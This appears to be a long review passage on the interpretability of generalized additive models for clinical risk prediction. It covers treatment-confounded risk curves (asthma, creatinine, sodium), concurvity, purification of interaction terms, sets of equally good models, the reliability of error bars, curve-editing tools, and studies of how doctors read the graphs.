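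A hypothetical example shows how filling in the average for untested patients produces the dip. Suppose that 12% of patients with a measured ratio near 332 die, compared with 5% of untested patients, and that 95 of every 100 patients recorded at exactly 332 are untested. The death rate at 332 is then about 5.4%, and a flexible curve drops there by almost 0.9 in log-odds. The drop matches the recorded data, but a patient with a measured ratio of 332 gets a predicted risk of 5.4% instead of 12%, so the jagged curve is also wrong for some patients. Its advantage is that readers can see the odd drop at 332 and ask what caused it.

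Giving missing values their own category, as InterpretML does by default, avoids the problem at 332 but can create another. Hospitals often order several blood tests together, so the same patients may lack all five results of a panel. The five "missing" categories then contain the same people, and the data cannot determine how to divide the effect among them. A reader who looks at only one of the five graphs could conclude that being untested matters little.

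The evidence is less certain for systolic blood pressure. The tree-based curves dip near 175, 200 and 225, while the spline and FLAM curves do not. Chang and colleagues think the dips are real and reflect more aggressive treatment above those thresholds. This is plausible, but their experiments give a reason to doubt it.

### Tests with known curves

Nobody knows the true curves for real patients, so Chang and colleagues created datasets for which they did:

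1. Train one kind of GAM on real data, such as a spline GAM on MIMIC-II.
2. Keep the patients' features but replace their outcomes with new ones generated from that model. Its curves are now the truth.
3. Train every kind of GAM on the new outcomes.
4. Measure how far each model's curves are from the true ones.

The simulations used five kinds of GAM to generate outcomes for six real datasets. Each method recovered the curves best when a model of its own kind had generated the outcomes. Splines recovered smooth curves well but jumpy ones badly. Tree-based models had the opposite problem, drawing a jump at 225 and a drop at 175 even when the true blood pressure curve was smooth. These are two of the three places where the same models found dips in the real data, so those dips may come partly from the algorithm.

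The researchers then scored each method by its worst result across the five sources. On each dataset, the method closest to the truth scores 100 and the one furthest from it scores 0. The table shows the scores for three of the datasets and the average across all six. XGBoost is a GAM here because each of its trees has a single split.

| Method | MIMIC-II | MIMIC-III | Pneumonia | Average of six |
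|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAM | 62.9 | 65.2 | 64.4 | 53.8 |
| XGBoost | 73.9 | 70.1 | 60.2 | 52.2 |
| EBM | 61.2 | 45.3 | 40.0 | 38.1 |
| Spline | 72.7 | 51.2 | 3.6 | 35.1 |
| Greedy EBM | 52.6 | 37.0 | 0 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 27.0 | 0 | 20.3 |

On this measure, the EBM is not clearly better than splines. Splines did better on both intensive-care datasets, and the EBM has a higher average only because of the pneumonia data. Without those data, splines would average 41 and the EBM 38.

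Chang and colleagues nevertheless recommend tree-based GAMs. They ranked five methods on six properties and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better. The EBM scored 12.5, XGBoost 13, FLAM 17, splines 22 and logistic regression 25.5. Two of the six properties are how widely a model spreads credit across features and how well it detects anomalies such as the dip at 332. Both are reasonable criteria, but they favour the EBM. Without them, the totals are 7.5 for XGBoost, 9 for FLAM, 10 for the EBM and 15 for splines. Caruana, an EBM developer, is a co-author, and the project came out of an internship at Microsoft Research.

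The study's evidence against splines is stronger than its evidence for the EBM. A spline GAM was the most likely to combine high accuracy with poor curves, particularly when the true relationship had jumps, so good test results are weaker evidence that its curves are right. However, the study did not include the small datasets for which statisticians often use splines, where smoothing can make up for a lack of patients.

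More recently, *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compared four ways of fitting an additive model and, encouragingly, found closely matching curves, even though one method produces step-shaped curves and others use smooth neural networks. The paper concludes that when two methods disagree about a curve in a range with plenty of data, at least one of them has not finished training. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but it can also arise because a spline with few knots cannot bend sharply enough, so that it smooths away the dip at 332 even when fully trained. The paper also acknowledges that matching curves are not guaranteed when features are strongly correlated.

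### Features that can replace each other

Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, as x₁ and x₂, and each extra unit of it adds 1 to the log-odds. One model might give each copy a slope of 0.5. Another might give x₁ a slope of 1.5 and x₂ a slope of −0.5. Whenever x₁ = x₂ = x, the two models agree:

0.5x + 0.5x = x = 1.5x − 0.5x

A reader of the first model would think that both measurements raise the risk, while a reader of the second would think that x₂ protects patients. Data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal cannot show which model is right, but the models' predictions diverge when the two values differ. For a patient with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 8, the first model adds 9 and the second adds 11.

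This is an extreme case of concurvity. If h(x₁) is almost equal to k(x₂) for all patients, a modeller can add any multiple of h to the first curve and subtract the same multiple of k from the second with almost no change in the predictions. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states formally that if a feature's curve is highly flexible and concurvity is present, the estimate can be wrong by any multiple of the shared component.

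A table of correlations does not always reveal the problem. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ follows a bell curve centred on zero and x₂ is its absolute value. The correlation between them is zero, because x₂ is large when x₁ is very high or very low. But a V-shaped curve for x₁ reproduces x₂ perfectly. A clinical equivalent would be a dataset that includes both body temperature and its distance from normal.

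Concurvity is common in medicine because illness affects many measurements at once. Ketenci and colleagues mention the Glasgow Coma Score, which rates a patient's consciousness by eye, verbal and motor responses. A patient who becomes less conscious tends to lose points on all three, so the three scores are correlated, which can distort their separate curves in a GAM. This was one reason Ketenci and colleagues trained each feature's function separately in ADHAM.

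*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* tests how well one feature can replace another. In an artificial dataset, the outcome depends directly on three features, X₁, X₅ and X₆, and X₅ is roughly the square of another feature, X₃. A NAM had a test error of 0.528 when given the three correct features and 0.539 when given X₃ instead of X₅. Each figure varied by about 0.01 between runs, so a developer could easily choose the wrong features and see almost no sign of it in the model's accuracy.

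### A penalty for overlapping curves

Siems and colleagues propose a way to make training choose between such solutions. They add a penalty to the loss:

loss + λ × average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of features

The penalty depends on the correlation between two features' contributions across patients. It is large when both curves raise the risk of the same patients, or when one curve cancels out the other. It works for models trained by backpropagation, such as NAMs, but not for standard EBMs.

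When two features were identical, the penalty made a NAM rely on only one of them, and the random starting weights determined which. When the features had a correlation of 0.9 and only x₁ affected the outcome, the NAM usually relied on x₁. The penalty therefore helps a NAM rely on the relevant feature only when the data contain some evidence about which one matters.

Siems and colleagues also trained 60 NAMs with different random starts on California house prices. Without the concurvity penalty, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. With it, both features made small contributions, and the importance of most features varied less between runs. For some correlated pairs, such as latitude and longitude, runs differed in which feature they relied on more. The penalty raised the average test error by 10%, from about 0.58 to 0.64. They report that small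 to moderate penalties reduced concurvity on several other datasets, including MIMIC-II and MIMIC-III, without a significant loss of accuracy.

Penalizing correlation also leaves other kinds of dependence in place. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* gives an example with two strongly correlated features. A stronger penalty made their curves less correlated, but one feature's contribution still depended non-linearly on the other's, so a reader still could not tell what each feature contributed. The paper suggests using a measure that detects non-linear dependence instead.

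This approach also conflicts with the advice of Chang and colleagues, who want credit spread over correlated features so that bias is not hidden. The penalty tends to concentrate credit in fewer features, so that each curve is easier to read. Which is better depends on the reader's purpose. Someone checking for discrimination should want the race curve to show any effect it can, while someone explaining a prediction to a doctor may prefer one clear curve to five that partly cancel out.

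### Moving effects between curves and heat maps

Pairwise terms add another ambiguity, because a heat map can absorb part of the curves of its two features. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, define a pure interaction as the part of a prediction that no sum of single-feature curves can express. Their method, purification, moves everything else out of the heat map:

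1. Take one row of the heat map, which corresponds to a single value of one feature, and average its cells, weighting each cell by how common it is.
2. Subtract this average from the row and add it to that feature's curve at the same value.
3. Do the same for every row and column, and repeat until all the averages are zero.
4. Centre the curves by moving their averages into the baseline.

Each step adds to one term exactly what it removes from another, so the predictions stay the same. For given weights, the result is unique.

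The earlier example of two drugs that are dangerous only together shows why the weights matter. The log-odds are −1 for patients who take both drugs and −3 for everyone else. All three rows in the table below give exactly these values.

| Version | Baseline | Rise in each drug's curve | Heat map value for both drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before purification | −3 | 0 | +2 |
| Purified, half of patients take each drug | −2.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
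| Purified, 10% of patients take each drug | −2.98 | 0.2 | +1.62 |

The purified versions assume that patients take the two drugs independently. If half of patients take drug B, drug A harms half of those who take it, and its curve rises by 1. If only 10% take drug B, the curve for drug A rises by 0.2. Both are correct averages for their own population, but a drug's curve at a hospital could become five times steeper only because more patients had started to take the other drug.

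Lengerich and colleagues recommend weighting by the true distribution of patients, but researchers have to estimate it, and different estimates can produce considerably different curves. In a GA2M for deaths in MIMIC-III, purification hardly changed the curve for age but clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which was part of many pairwise terms. The shape of the blood urea nitrogen curve near a value of 50 depended on the weights. Purification changed the curves more in boosted trees that learned single and pairwise effects together, because the GA2M fits its curves before its heat maps.

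Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification does not change the predictions, so the jaggedness must already have been in the heat maps, where it is harder to see. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that tree-based models fit noise in their pairwise terms.

*Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) describes an alternative that fits two smooth curves to each heat map's output and transfers them to the single-feature terms. Both methods make the division between curves and heat maps consistent. Neither can determine how to divide credit between two correlated features, because they move effects only between a heat map and the curves for its own two features.

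### The set of good models

Researchers can study the Rashomon set, which contains all the nearly best models, instead of picking one model. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to do this for GAMs whose curves are step functions with few steps. Once the positions of the steps are fixed, a model is a list of step heights. The lists that keep the loss below a limit, such as 1% above the lowest possible, form a single rounded region. The researchers approximate this region with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions, from which a computer can quickly draw thousands of models.

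They used this method to check the PF ratio in MIMIC-II. Of 10,000 models drawn from the ellipsoid, 7,012 jumped downward at about 330, and some of the others jumped upward there. The 70% share depends on how the researchers sampled the models, so it is not the probability that the downward jump is real. But if good models can jump in either direction, the data do little to determine that part of the curve.

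Chang and colleagues attribute the dip to untested patients, in which case many of those patients should be recorded at exactly 332. That is hard to reconcile with the model that Zhong and colleagues examined, where the step contained only 0.012% of the patients, or about three people if the dataset was the same size. Perhaps their step was a narrow band next to 332, or the two teams had prepared the data differently. Counting the patients at 332 and checking how many were ever tested would settle the question better than fitting another model.

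The method gives a firmer result for blood glucose in a diabetes dataset. Glucose was the most important feature on average, and it remained important even in the good model that relied on it least, so its importance does not depend on which good model a researcher fits. The blood pressure curve fitted to the same data jumped at about 60. Zhong and colleagues found a good model in which this curve only falls, but when they specified particular curves without the jump, the closest good models still had a small jump.

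The existence of many good models supports Rudin's claim that an accurate, readable model is likely to exist. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noise in the data produces this large set of good models. Advocates who cite the set when they discuss accuracy must also accept that the larger it is, the less reason there is to treat any one model's curves as the truth.

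For a hospital, the number of decisions affected may matter more than the shapes of the curves. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a measure called ambiguity, which is how many people would get a different decision under some other good model. Its example is bail, but a hospital could count the pneumonia patients whose predicted risk would cross the admission threshold under another good model. If there are few such patients, the differences between the curves have little effect on who is admitted, though they could still mislead someone who edits the model. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* recommends showing experts several good models and letting them choose, since they may know which of two correlated features is the more plausible cause. However, the experts would then have many more curves to read, with 230 for five versions of the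 pneumonia model.

### What the error bars leave out

The error bars on an EBM's graphs show how much a curve depends on which patients were sampled, but not how much it depends on the choice of algorithm. If every spline fitted to the resampled data smooths away the dip at 332, the splines will differ little and the error bars will be narrow.

Error bars also miss the uncertainty about how to divide credit between correlated features. An EBM that cycles through two identical features splits the credit almost equally every time it is trained, even though a split of 1.5 and −0.5 would predict just as well. Consistent with this, Zhong and colleagues trained EBMs on many subsets of the data to map the set of good models, but the resulting models were too similar to represent the whole set.

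In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested error bars on artificial data with known answers. They trained EBMs on 1,000 cases, resampled the data 250 times and calculated intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it 29% of the time with 5 features and 51% with 20. These figures are for the model's total prediction, not single curves, but they are low enough to cast doubt on the error bars in general. A likely reason is that resampling measures how much the estimates vary but misses any error they all share.

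Fang and colleagues propose a modified EBM that averages its trees instead of adding them up. This makes each curve's behaviour predictable enough to calculate its interval directly, without retraining the model hundreds of times. On the same artificial data, the new intervals for the total prediction contained the true value about 95% of the time. They were also much wider. With 5 features, their average width was 2.6, compared with 0.4 for the resampled EBMs, so the resampled intervals had made the model look nearly seven times as precise.

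Clinicians cannot yet rely on these intervals for risk models. The theory covers numeric outcomes, and Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes such as death for future work. It also assumes that the true relation is additive and that the features do not overlap too much. Intensive-care measurements often overlap, and readers most need to know how uncertain a curve is when they do.

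## What the curves say about cause, and whether to edit them

A risk curve describes what happened to patients under the care they received, so it can mislead a doctor even if it is accurate and looks the same whichever algorithm fits it. The asthma term in the pneumonia model is the standard example. Some advocates of additive models would edit such a term before doctors use the model, but editing it correctly requires causal knowledge that hospital records often don't provide.

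### Three kinds of risk

The observed risk under usual care is the share of similar patients who die when doctors treat them as they did in the past. The untreated risk is the share who would die without a particular treatment. The effect of changing a feature is how much the risk would change if someone altered that feature, for example by bringing down a fever.

A GAM fitted to hospital records estimates the observed risk. For a group of similar patients, this is

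observed risk = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀

where q is the share who received the treatment, r₁ is the death rate among them and r₀ is the death rate among the rest. Suppose that 90% of asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 5% die, and that 20% of those who stay at home die. The observed risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. It would also be 6.5% if half of them went to intensive care and the two death rates were 5% and 8%. The model gives the same prediction in both cases, although staying at home is far more dangerous in the first. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know r₀ and r₁ separately, and the model gives only their mixture.

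*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in QRISK3, a British model of the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Its developers used data on people who were not taking statins at the start, but did not account for those who started taking them later. If statins work, the predictions are lower than the risk without them. A doctor who reads a prediction as the risk without statins may withhold them from people who need them.

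The curves are no better a guide to the effect of changing a feature. *Making predictions under interventions* describes a practice, thought to be widespread, of entering the values a patient is expected to have after treatment and reading off the new risk. The result is unlikely to be accurate unless the model is causal. In the pneumonia model, a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log-odds. A drug that lowered the temperature would remove that contribution from the prediction, but the patient would still have the infection that caused the fever.

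Caruana and colleagues warned against causal readings in 2015. They wrote that the model is based on correlation, and that adding or removing features and retraining it would change some of its graphs. They could not say why predicted risk jumps at about 67 and 86 years of age. Possible explanations included overfitting, correlation with something unmeasured, and a real event such as retirement and a change of insurer.

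### How treatment thresholds bend a curve

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) uses this weakness as a source of information. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. For instance, APACHE II and SOFA, another intensive-care score, both have a threshold at 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If the treatment works, the risk curve should change visibly near the threshold.

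The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Without treatment, the risk of death rises with the result of a blood test. With treatment, it is 14% whatever the result, so doctors should ideally treat everyone above 4. Under the strict rule, they treat only patients at 6 or above. Under the loose rule, the share they treat rises gradually from none at 4 to everyone at 8.

| Test result | Untreated risk | Observed risk, strict rule | Share treated, loose rule | Observed risk, loose rule |
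|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| 5 | 17% | 17% | 25% | 16.3% |
| 6 | 20% | 14% | 50% | 17% |
| 7 | 23% | 14% | 75% | 16.3% |
| 8 | 26% | 14% | 100% | 14% |

Under the strict rule, observed risk drops suddenly from almost 20% just below 6 to 14% at 6. Under the loose rule, it peaks in the middle. In both cases, a model trained on the records would rate a patient at 8 as no riskier than one at 4, although the patient at 8 would have nearly twice the risk without treatment. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight such cases, pairing each of four assumptions about the treatment's effect with strict and loose adherence to a threshold. Every oddity in the resulting curves was a jump or a reversal.

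They then devised a test for each and applied both to the curves of an EBM:

1. **Jumps.** Replace the step at a threshold with a straight line between the neighbouring points. Calculate how probable the patients' actual outcomes are under each version, and subtract the logarithms. A large difference in favour of the step suggests a real jump.
2. **Reversals.** Calculate the slope at each point of the curve and use a statistical method to find where its sign changes. Keep only the peaks, because a valley usually marks the healthy range.

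Repeating the process on resampled patients gives a confidence interval for each result.

The test for jumps favours the step if it uses the same patients the EBM was fitted to, because the step was fitted to their data and the straight line was not. In the simulations described earlier, tree-based GAMs also produced jumps in blood pressure curves that were smooth by construction, and resampling does not reveal such errors. A jump is therefore more convincing if there is evidence that doctors' behaviour changes at the same value.

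### From MIMIC-II to MIMIC-IV

Lengerich and colleagues first examined pneumonia records from 78 US hospitals, collected in 1987 and 1988. Risk rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80, and patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL were more likely to survive than their other features suggested. The odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and over 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

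They then compared intensive-care patients in the three versions of MIMIC, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays.

| Feature | Shape of the risk curve | Change between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Steep rise from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then flat up to 100 | Much weaker in later versions |
| Age | Jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | First three smoothed, 80 still visible |
| Sodium | Rises above 145 mEq/L, falls from 150 | Present in all three |
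| Creatinine | Peaks at 3 to 5 mg/dL, then falls | Stronger in MIMIC-IV than in MIMIC-III |

The sodium curve is the most worrying for using such a model to allocate care. Sodium above 145, the upper end of the healthy range, usually means a patient is dehydrated, and higher values are more dangerous. Yet the model predicted a lower risk for patients above 155 than for patients at 145. Any accurate model trained on these records would learn the same pattern and could direct treatment away from the patients who need it most.

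MIMIC-IV also records treatments, so the researchers could plot how often doctors gave them at each sodium and creatinine level. Water and electrolyte replacement increased where the sodium curve turns down. Continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis used in intensive care, became much more common at a creatinine of 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that giving such care to patients with lower creatinine might save more of them.

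MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV starts in 2008. Because the two overlap, the comparison over time is less clear than it would be with three separate periods.

### What else could produce the same shapes

The treatment records show that doctors respond to these thresholds, but not that their response caused the fall in deaths. For creatinine, there is a strong alternative explanation.

Creatinine comes from muscle, so a low value can mean that a patient is frail. Excess fluid also dilutes it. *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,600 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury who received dialysis. Within 30 days, 44.9% of those with creatinine below 4 mg/dL died, compared with 21.9% of those at 4 or above. After adjustment for age, other diseases, vital signs and laboratory tests,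 the odds of death were still 77% higher in the low group. A smaller group from MIMIC-III showed the same pattern. *Continuous renal replacement therapy outcomes in acute kidney injury* likewise reports lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.56) when creatinine was above 3 at the start of CRRT.

Differences in who received dialysis cannot explain a pattern among patients who all received it, but these studies do not rule out a treatment effect in the wider intensive-care population. Doctors who start dialysis at a low creatinine often have another urgent reason, and in the first study the low-creatinine patients were more likely to be on a ventilator or on drugs to support blood pressure. Both explanations could be partly right.

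Randomised trials test earlier dialysis more directly. *Accelerated versus standard initiation of renal replacement therapy for critically ill patients* combined ten trials with 4,753 patients and found no overall difference in deaths (odds ratio 0.96, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.07). Mortality was lower with an early start among surgical patients and those on CRRT, but Magner, Clark and Hiremath (2021), in *Letter to the editor regarding “Accelerated versus standard initiation”*, point out that these findings come from subgroup analyses. The trials did not test a creatinine threshold as such, but they are a reason not to treat the hump in the creatinine curve as evidence that more patients should have dialysis.

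The asthma pattern also has several possible causes. *Impact of chronic respiratory diseases on re-intubation rate in critically ill patients* found that intensive care patients with asthma had lower mortality, even after adjusting for their younger age. It lists early admission, milder disease and a rapid response to treatment as proposed reasons. Influenza research discussed in *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* casts doubt on the explanation of milder disease, because asthmatic patients were more likely to arrive with severe breathing problems. That research suggests that steroids taken before admission contributed.

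The distinction matters when deciding whether to admit a patient. Steroids that a patient has already taken still help if the patient is sent home, but intensive care helps only if the patient is admitted. If steroids account for part of the asthma term, that part legitimately lowers the predicted risk.

### Deleting the asthma term

An asthma term of ln(0.8) ≈ −0.22 reduces the odds by 20%. For an asthmatic patient whose predicted risk would be 30% without the term, it lowers the log-odds from −0.85 to −1.07 and the risk to about 26%. If a hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, deleting the term would lead it to admit additional asthmatic patients, those whose risk without the term is between 10% and about 12%.

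Deleting the asthma term makes the model treat asthma as irrelevant, but the model still doesn't predict the untreated risk. Suppose again that 5% of a group of asthmatic patients die in intensive care and 20% would die at home. Removing a term of −0.22 raises a prediction of 5% to only about 6%. To reach 20%, an editor would have to add 1.56 to the log-odds, and no curve in the model gives that number. Caruana and colleagues suggested redrawing the term so that asthma raises the risk, but editors would have to use medical judgement or another study to set its height.

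The signal may also remain in other terms. A patient with asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain has predicted odds of death at least 54% lower than an otherwise similar patient with none of them (0.8 × 0.82 × 0.7 ≈ 0.46). After an editor deletes the asthma term, the predicted odds are still at least 43% lower. If developers instead remove the asthma feature and retrain the model, related features such as wheezing can take over some of its effect because of concurvity. Keeping the feature during training and deleting its term afterwards is usually safer, because the term will have absorbed at least part of the pattern.

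Developers could also change the data. Caruana and colleagues mention recording every asthmatic patient as having died, to reflect the intensive care they needed, but note that this confuses care with death. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, propose adding a feature for whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. They expect the asthma term to show a higher risk once the model is retrained. This could work for care received before the prediction, but not for intensive care that starts afterwards, because nobody knows when making the prediction who will receive it.

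### Tools for editing curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a free tool for editing a GAM in a web browser. A user selects part of a curve and can drag it, flatten it, join its ends with a straight line or set it to zero. The user can also replace it with the closest curve that never falls, with more weight given to values that many patients have. After each edit, the tool recalculates accuracy for all patients or a subgroup and shows which other features are unusual among the patients affected. It logs the edits, and users have to confirm each one before saving.

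Wang and colleagues edited the pneumonia model with a physician. They removed the effect of asthma, which they called conservative because the true risk might be higher. They also raised the curve for patients over 100 to match the curve for slightly younger patients. This second change affected 28 of 5,000 patients, disproportionately women, and turned two correct predictions into false alarms.

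Their other model concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 26,564 children. Its risk curve dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104°F (39.4 to 40°C). The physician suspected that doctors had waited to see whether fever drugs worked, and flattened the dip so that the model would not make these children look healthier than they were. Many of the lowest blood pressure readings were probably errors, but the team still raised the predicted risk for children with very low blood pressure because they preferred false alarms to missed cases.

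The sepsis edits have two problems. First, the outcome in the data was whether a child received treatment for sepsis, so the original curves describe doctors' decisions, and the edited curves mix those decisions with one physician's view of the danger. Second, the edits build a preference for false alarms over missed cases into the curves, which makes the predicted risks harder to interpret and can spoil their calibration. Such a preference is normally a reason to lower the threshold for action, which leaves the predicted risks unchanged.

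Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users could overfit a model, add bias or manipulate its predictions. One data scientist who tried the tool worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Checking accuracy on past records offers limited protection, because even a model edited to show the correct untreated risk for asthmatic patients would look badly calibrated on those records.

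Monotonic constraints impose a similar judgement during training. They remove an implausible fall in a curve but cannot recover the risk that treatment has hidden. Under the loose rule in the table above, with equal numbers of patients at each level, the closest curve that never falls is 14% at level 4 and about 15.9% from levels 5 to 8, but the untreated risk at level 8 is 26%. The constraint also lowers the prediction at level 6 from 17% to about 15.9%.

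Chen and Zhang tested a constrained NAM on data from 470 patients who had surgery for lung cancer, 70 of whom died within a year. An ordinary NAM gave coughing more weight than coughing up blood or breathlessness, and the constrained version corrected this. The AUROC was 0.648 without the constraint and 0.662 with it, but the test set contained only 16 deaths, and neither model classified any of those patients as likely to die. Chen and Zhang say that their model is not causal and that experts should choose the constraints.

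### Modelling the treatment

If the records include who received which treatment, researchers can try to estimate the untreated risk directly. One method, inverse probability weighting, lets each untreated patient stand in for similar patients who were treated. Suppose a hospital has seen 2,000 asthmatic patients:

| Illness | Patients | Stayed at home | Died at home | Weight of each home patient |
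|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,200 | 180 | 18 (10%) | 6.7 |
| Severe | 800 | 20 | 7 (35%) | 40 |

Of the 200 patients at home, 25 (12.5%) died. This understates the untreated risk for all 2,000 patients because most of those at home had mild illness. Weighting the deaths gives about 400 (18 × 6.7 + 7 × 40), or a risk of 20%. Developers can fit a GAM with the same weights so that its curves describe untreated risk.

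Van Geloven and colleagues list the assumptions behind such estimates. Researchers must have measured everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors also kept patients in hospital because they looked unwell, and nobody recorded that, the 20% is wrong. Some patients of every kind must also have gone untreated. In the example, the estimate for severe illness depends on 20 people, and one more death among them would raise the overall figure by two percentage points. If every severely ill patient had gone to intensive care, the data would not show their risk at home. The Covid-19 treatment model built around a NAM needs similar assumptions to estimate the drugs' true effects.

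A less ambitious approach is to show doctors which treatments a prediction assumes. In *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions*, Loreaux, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 18,335 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III to predict death and 13 treatments from the first 24 hours of data. Two men in their eighties had similarly low predicted risks of death after heart bypass surgery, but the network predicted that one would need diuretics and the other would need a transfusion, fluids and drugs to raise his blood pressure. A doctor who saw only the second man's risk score might have concluded that he needed little care.

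For a pneumonia patient with asthma, such a display could show a low risk of death beside a high probability of intensive care, without anyone editing the model. It would not show the patient's risk at home, and Loreaux and colleagues had not yet tested it with clinicians. The idea also suits additive models, since Lengerich and colleagues already plotted treatment curves below their risk curves.

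### Whether an edited model helps patients

Lengerich and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer transparent models because people can see and correct the effects of past treatment, but that only prospective studies can establish whether the thresholds cause harm. London objects that correcting the asthma term leaves every other term describing usual care, and the arithmetic above supports this objection. Still, if a hospital has to use the model for admissions, deleting a term that would send asthmatic patients home is a sensible precaution, as long as nobody presents the result as untreated risk.

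*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) shows why a single correction may not last. In its example, a model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of surviving severe lung failure, and the hospital offers a form of artificial lung support only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The excluded patients die, and a model retrained on the new records puts such patients' chance of survival at 0%. Conversely, if doctors act on a model's warnings and prevent the predicted events, the model appears to overestimate risk. Developers who retrain an edited model would therefore have to inspect its curves again, because the new records also reflect care guided by the edited model.

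Neither the 2015 pneumonia study nor the GAM Changer study tested how an edited model affected patient outcomes. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it over time. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some hospitals or wards use a model and others do not. Adding a third group that uses the unedited model would show the effect of the edits. But if that model is likely to lead clinicians to send high-risk patients home, a hospital could not ethically include the group.

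## What clinicians and developers do with the curves

Someone has to notice a bad curve before anyone can edit it. Advocates of additive models expect people who see the graphs to understand them, catch the model's errors and make better decisions. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Doctors have taken part in studies of understanding and error-finding, but the participants in the main experiments on decisions were members of the public.

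### How well doctors read the graphs

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues tested 12 doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive care department of University Hospital Münster in Germany for *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020). The researchers trained a GA2M on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay. From the model's 68 graphs, they picked four curves and four heat maps, half of which contradicted medical knowledge. The doctors watched a ten-minute video about the model and then answered questions on each graph.

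The doctors were right 91% of the time when reading a value off a graph. They also answered yes-or-no questions about the shapes, such as whether a respiratory rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30, and got 83% right. Guessing would give 50%, so people who knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same as the doctors did. Specialists scored 89% and doctors in training 78%. Heat maps were not much harder than curves. The doctors typically rated themselves "certain" that they understood a graph, so some of them were probably confident about a wrong reading.

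The doctors also had to say whether they would keep each graph in the model, and on this they agreed no more than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 at chance level, was 0.01. Some doctors kept most of the graphs and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only the graphs that matched what they knew. The study was small, with twelve doctors and eight graphs, but the upper end of the confidence interval for alpha was only 0.10. Two hospitals that each asked one doctor to approve the same model could therefore end up with quite different models.

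These doctors reviewed a simplified model that used the average and spread of 17 measurements and had an AUROC of 0.850. A GA2M with all 714 available features had an AUROC of 0.872, about the same as the best neural network on that task (0.870), but it would have had far too many graphs to review.

Reading a curve correctly is also not enough to understand a prediction, because the contributions add up in log-odds. *Are logistic models really interpretable* reports a user study in which logistic models, which work on the same scale, gave people limited and misleading explanations. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) proposes measuring visual features of the curves so that developers can estimate, without recruiting users, how much effort a graph takes to read. Its user study compared those measures with how much effort people felt they were making, which does not show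 whether they read the graph correctly.

### Four hours with 85 graphs

In 2022, Hegselmann and colleagues had clinicians inspect their complete EBM for predicting readmission to intensive care. The data came from the same hospital and covered 2006 to 2019. The researchers excluded 3,975 stays without three days of follow-up there, which removed patients who went home or to another institution soon after intensive care.

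A senior intensive-care physician, a senior physician responsible for the department's data, and the model's developer inspected 80 curves and five heat maps. They agreed beforehand on four faults to look for, and a graph could have more than one.

| Fault | Graphs with the fault | Graphs removed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats an unfair difference in care | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects how the data were recorded | 8 | 6 |
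| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Cannot be interpreted | 17 | 10 |

After four hours, the team had found faults in 33 graphs and removed 18 of them. They kept the other 15 because the fault was not clear enough or affected too few patients. The removed graphs included all five heat maps, which were the five most important terms in the model. The team could see what each heat map computed but not what it meant clinically. They also removed a curve on which a haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of about 25 to 28% raised the risk, while slightly lower values reduced it. Doctors would expect the risk to keep rising as the haematocrit falls.

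The most useful discovery was a problem that nobody had raised before the inspection. It concerned partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how fast blood clots. Histograms of the patients' values showed that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. Five curves contained patterns from the old procedure that would not apply to future patients.

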